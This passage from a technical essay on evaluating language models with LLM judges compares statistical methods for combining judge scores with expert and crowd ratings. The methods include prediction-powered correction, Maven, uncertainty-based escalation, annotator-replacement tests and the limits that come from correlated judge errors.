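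Requesters typically check an LLM judge against a convenient set of human ratings, report the agreement, and then rely on the judge alone. Kim's method instead keeps the human ratings in the final estimate, so the estimate is valid even when the judge is bad. This holds only if the requester chooses the items for human review at random, or at least with known probabilities. If experts review only short answers, the correction may be wrong for long ones.

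The planning rule relies on a pilot estimate of ρ, which can easily be wrong. With 30 pilot items, an observed correlation of 0.84 is compatible with true values from about 0.69 to 0.92. If the true value is 0.7, Kim's 65 human ratings will be only as precise as about 124 ratings, instead of 200. The combined estimate will still be unbiased, but a correctly computed confidence interval will be wider than planned. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of ρ.

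A judge may also be much better at some questions than others. In the study of supportive messages by Kumar and colleagues, agreement between experts and language models ranged from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across the 21 questions. Kim considers collecting more human ratings where the judge is weak. One example has two kinds of items, with 500 of each, and ρ² is 0.8 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. The best plan uses 94 human ratings, 33 on the first kind and 61 on the second. Kim compares this with a plan that uses 195, but that plan puts most of the human ratings where the judge is strongest. An even split would take about 101, so the best plan saves only seven or eight ratings. In Kim's other comparisons with even splits, the savings are at most 12.9%.

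### Maven

Maven is a more elaborate way to combine experts and a crowd, and Meta uses it to measure models in production. Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg (2026) designed it for yes/no tasks and describe it in *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels*. It is a hierarchical Bayesian model that estimates the quality of the labels and the performance of the model being evaluated together. It then fills in the missing expert labels, so the requester can calculate several performance measures from the same data.

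Maven also uses the evaluated model's own scores, but only to rank the items. This makes it less sensitive to differences in how widely models spread their scores. In tests on simulated and real data, Maven's estimates were less biased than those from crowd labels alone and had lower variance than those from expert labels alone.

The paper's conference abstract reports that for one production model, Maven cut labelling costs by 42% without losing precision, and its estimate was indistinguishable from the experts' own. For the simpler prediction-powered estimate to save as much, the correlation between crowd and expert labels would need to be about 0.65 if crowd labels were free, and about 0.92 at the crowd and expert prices used here. A result from one production model is weak evidence of what other requesters would save.

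A model that fills in missing labels relies on assumptions about the crowd's errors. If the crowd starts making a new kind of mistake that appears in few of the expert-labelled items, such a model can fill in wrong answers with too much confidence. A prediction-powered estimate from a random sample doesn't have this weakness, but it may need more expert labels. It is therefore sensible to calculate both estimates and check for a large difference between them.

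### Sending only uncertain items to people

Many requesters would rather spend expert time on difficult items than on a random sample. The idea predates LLM judges. *Mix and Match* (2018), a study of search results, used crowd ratings for most documents and sent trusted raters those the crowd disagreed about or that mattered most to the final score. Facebook (2020) described a content-moderation system that added another human review only when its confidence in a decision was too low.

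*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied this to LLM judges. A small, cheap model rates an item first. If it isn't confident enough, the item goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident, the item gets no automatic rating. Models tend to overstate their confidence, so the researchers showed the judge examples of several people's preferences, had it imitate each person, and treated it as uncertain when the imitated ratings differed. They used a set of human ratings (500 in one experiment) to find a confidence threshold that would meet a chosen level of agreement with people.

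On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the method rated 79.1% of items and agreed with people on more than 80% of those. The two cheaper models produced 88.1% of these ratings. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the method automatically rated only 55.7% of items. The judges were GPT-4-era models, so a current judge might rate more.

High agreement on the confident items doesn't guarantee the right winner. Suppose B is better than A on 550 of 1,000 items, experts rate the 209 uncertain ones perfectly, and the judge is wrong on 20% of the other 791, or 158 items. If two thirds of those errors favour A, B loses a net 53 items and appears to win only 49.7%. The requester won't notice, because no expert has rated the confident items. Dorner and colleagues raise a related concern, that a judge may abstain more often when the evaluated model does well or badly.

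*Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* describes two further difficulties. Escalating an item to an expert too late leaves wrong labels in the data, while escalating too early wastes the expert's time. When earlier ratings determine which items get more ratings, ordinary confidence intervals may be invalid.

A safer design sends experts a larger random share of the uncertain items than of the confident ones, for example half and a tenth. The correction then counts each difference between expert and judge ratings twice for an uncertain item and ten times for a confident one, to make up for the items experts didn't rate. This keeps the estimate unbiased while still directing more expert time to difficult items.

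### Tests for replacing human raters

Some requesters want to stop buying human ratings altogether. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a test of whether an LLM's ratings are good enough to replace a person's. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how closely the LLM and that rater match the remaining raters on each item. It then calculates the share of items on which the LLM is at least as close as the rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the LLM. The LLM beats that rater if its share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus ε, an allowance for the higher cost of human work. For example, with ε = 0.1, an LLM with a share of 80% could beat a rater with 85%, given enough items. The LLM passes if it beats at least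 half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models and four prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the ten. That is encouraging, but trying many combinations on each dataset made it more likely that at least one would pass.

The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare in crowd work. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Many times over, it draws a random set of items and at least three human ratings of each, calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one rating per item with the LLM's, and calculates alpha again. The LLM passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than a set percentage, which is 10% by default for the panel size used to calibrate the test. For example, if alpha among people is 0.40, disagreement may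 rise from 0.60 to 0.66, so alpha may fall to 0.34.

With a standard prompt, 18 language models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompts for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a model's pass on one task is weak evidence that it will pass on another. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when agreement among people is below 0.2, because people then share too little opinion for the LLM to match.

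Both tests measure closeness to other raters, so an LLM that favors long answers, as the crowd does, can pass easily. Raters who secretly use chatbots would also make the LLM look better. Passing shows that the LLM is a reasonable substitute for a typical rater on that task, but not that its errors affect models A and B equally.

Replacement tests are also expensive for a single campaign. Three expert ratings on each of 100 items cost $5,868 at the earlier price, more than the $5,144 for the whole expert-only evaluation. A replacement test makes sense when the company will reuse the judge many times on similar outputs, but correcting the judge with an expert sample is cheaper for a single decision.

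### Judging a model better than the judge

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many expert ratings any unbiased correction can save. If the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, ρ² is at most 0.5, and the requester still needs at least half as many expert ratings as without the judge.

When most answers are right, a judge's rate of agreement with experts is a poor guide to how many expert ratings it can save. Suppose a model gets 90 answers out of 100 right, and the judge agrees with experts on 90 of the 100. In the best case, the judge marks as wrong all ten wrong answers and ten right ones, so ρ² is 0.44 and the judge saves at most 44% of the expert ratings. A judge that called every answer right would also agree with experts 90% of the time, but it would save none.

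Uncorrected scores can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 15 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers as wrong because they contradict its own, and it marks the models' errors as right because it makes the same ones. A's true score is 85 and B's is 95, but the judge gives A 95 and B 85. Dorner and colleagues point out that requesters have to estimate the correction separately for each model, because a judge's bias can differ between models in this way.

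In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the possible savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. These judges are old now, but the proof applies to any generation of models and to crowd raters less accurate than the model they evaluate.

The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the possible saving rises to a factor of four. The limit also rarely applies when two models of similar quality are compared directly, because it would apply only if the judge agreed with experts no more often than the evaluated model wins. Disagreement among the experts is usually the tighter limit in such comparisons.

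### Nine judges with two votes

Adding more LLM judges is a poor way to raise ρ because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiment, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

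If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, their votes carry as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. For the nine judges, φ was 0.39, so they were worth 2.18 votes. Five judges would be worth almost two, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would never exceed 2.6.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the two judges in each of the three most closely correlated pairs came from different model families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly. On a separate set of 1,000 pairs of model answers, which is closer to ordinary rating work, the nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes.

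The table compares a majority vote of all nine with the best single judge.

| Task | Nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, first dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better model answer | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Dawid-Skene, which gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate, didn't help much either. It scored 70.7% on the first dataset, slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

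Kohli estimates that ten people's votes would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three tasks with 100 human labels per item. The comparison with models favours people because the human majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people share can't count as an error.

Unanimous votes can also be wrong. On the first dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). A requester who sent people only the items with split votes would pay for 681 human reviews and still miss those 29 errors.

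In the campaign above, eight more judges would cost $240, about as much as 12 expert ratings. The nine-judge panel was barely better than the best single judge on one task and worse on the other three. The requester needs human ratings to find the best judge, and the expert sample already provides them.
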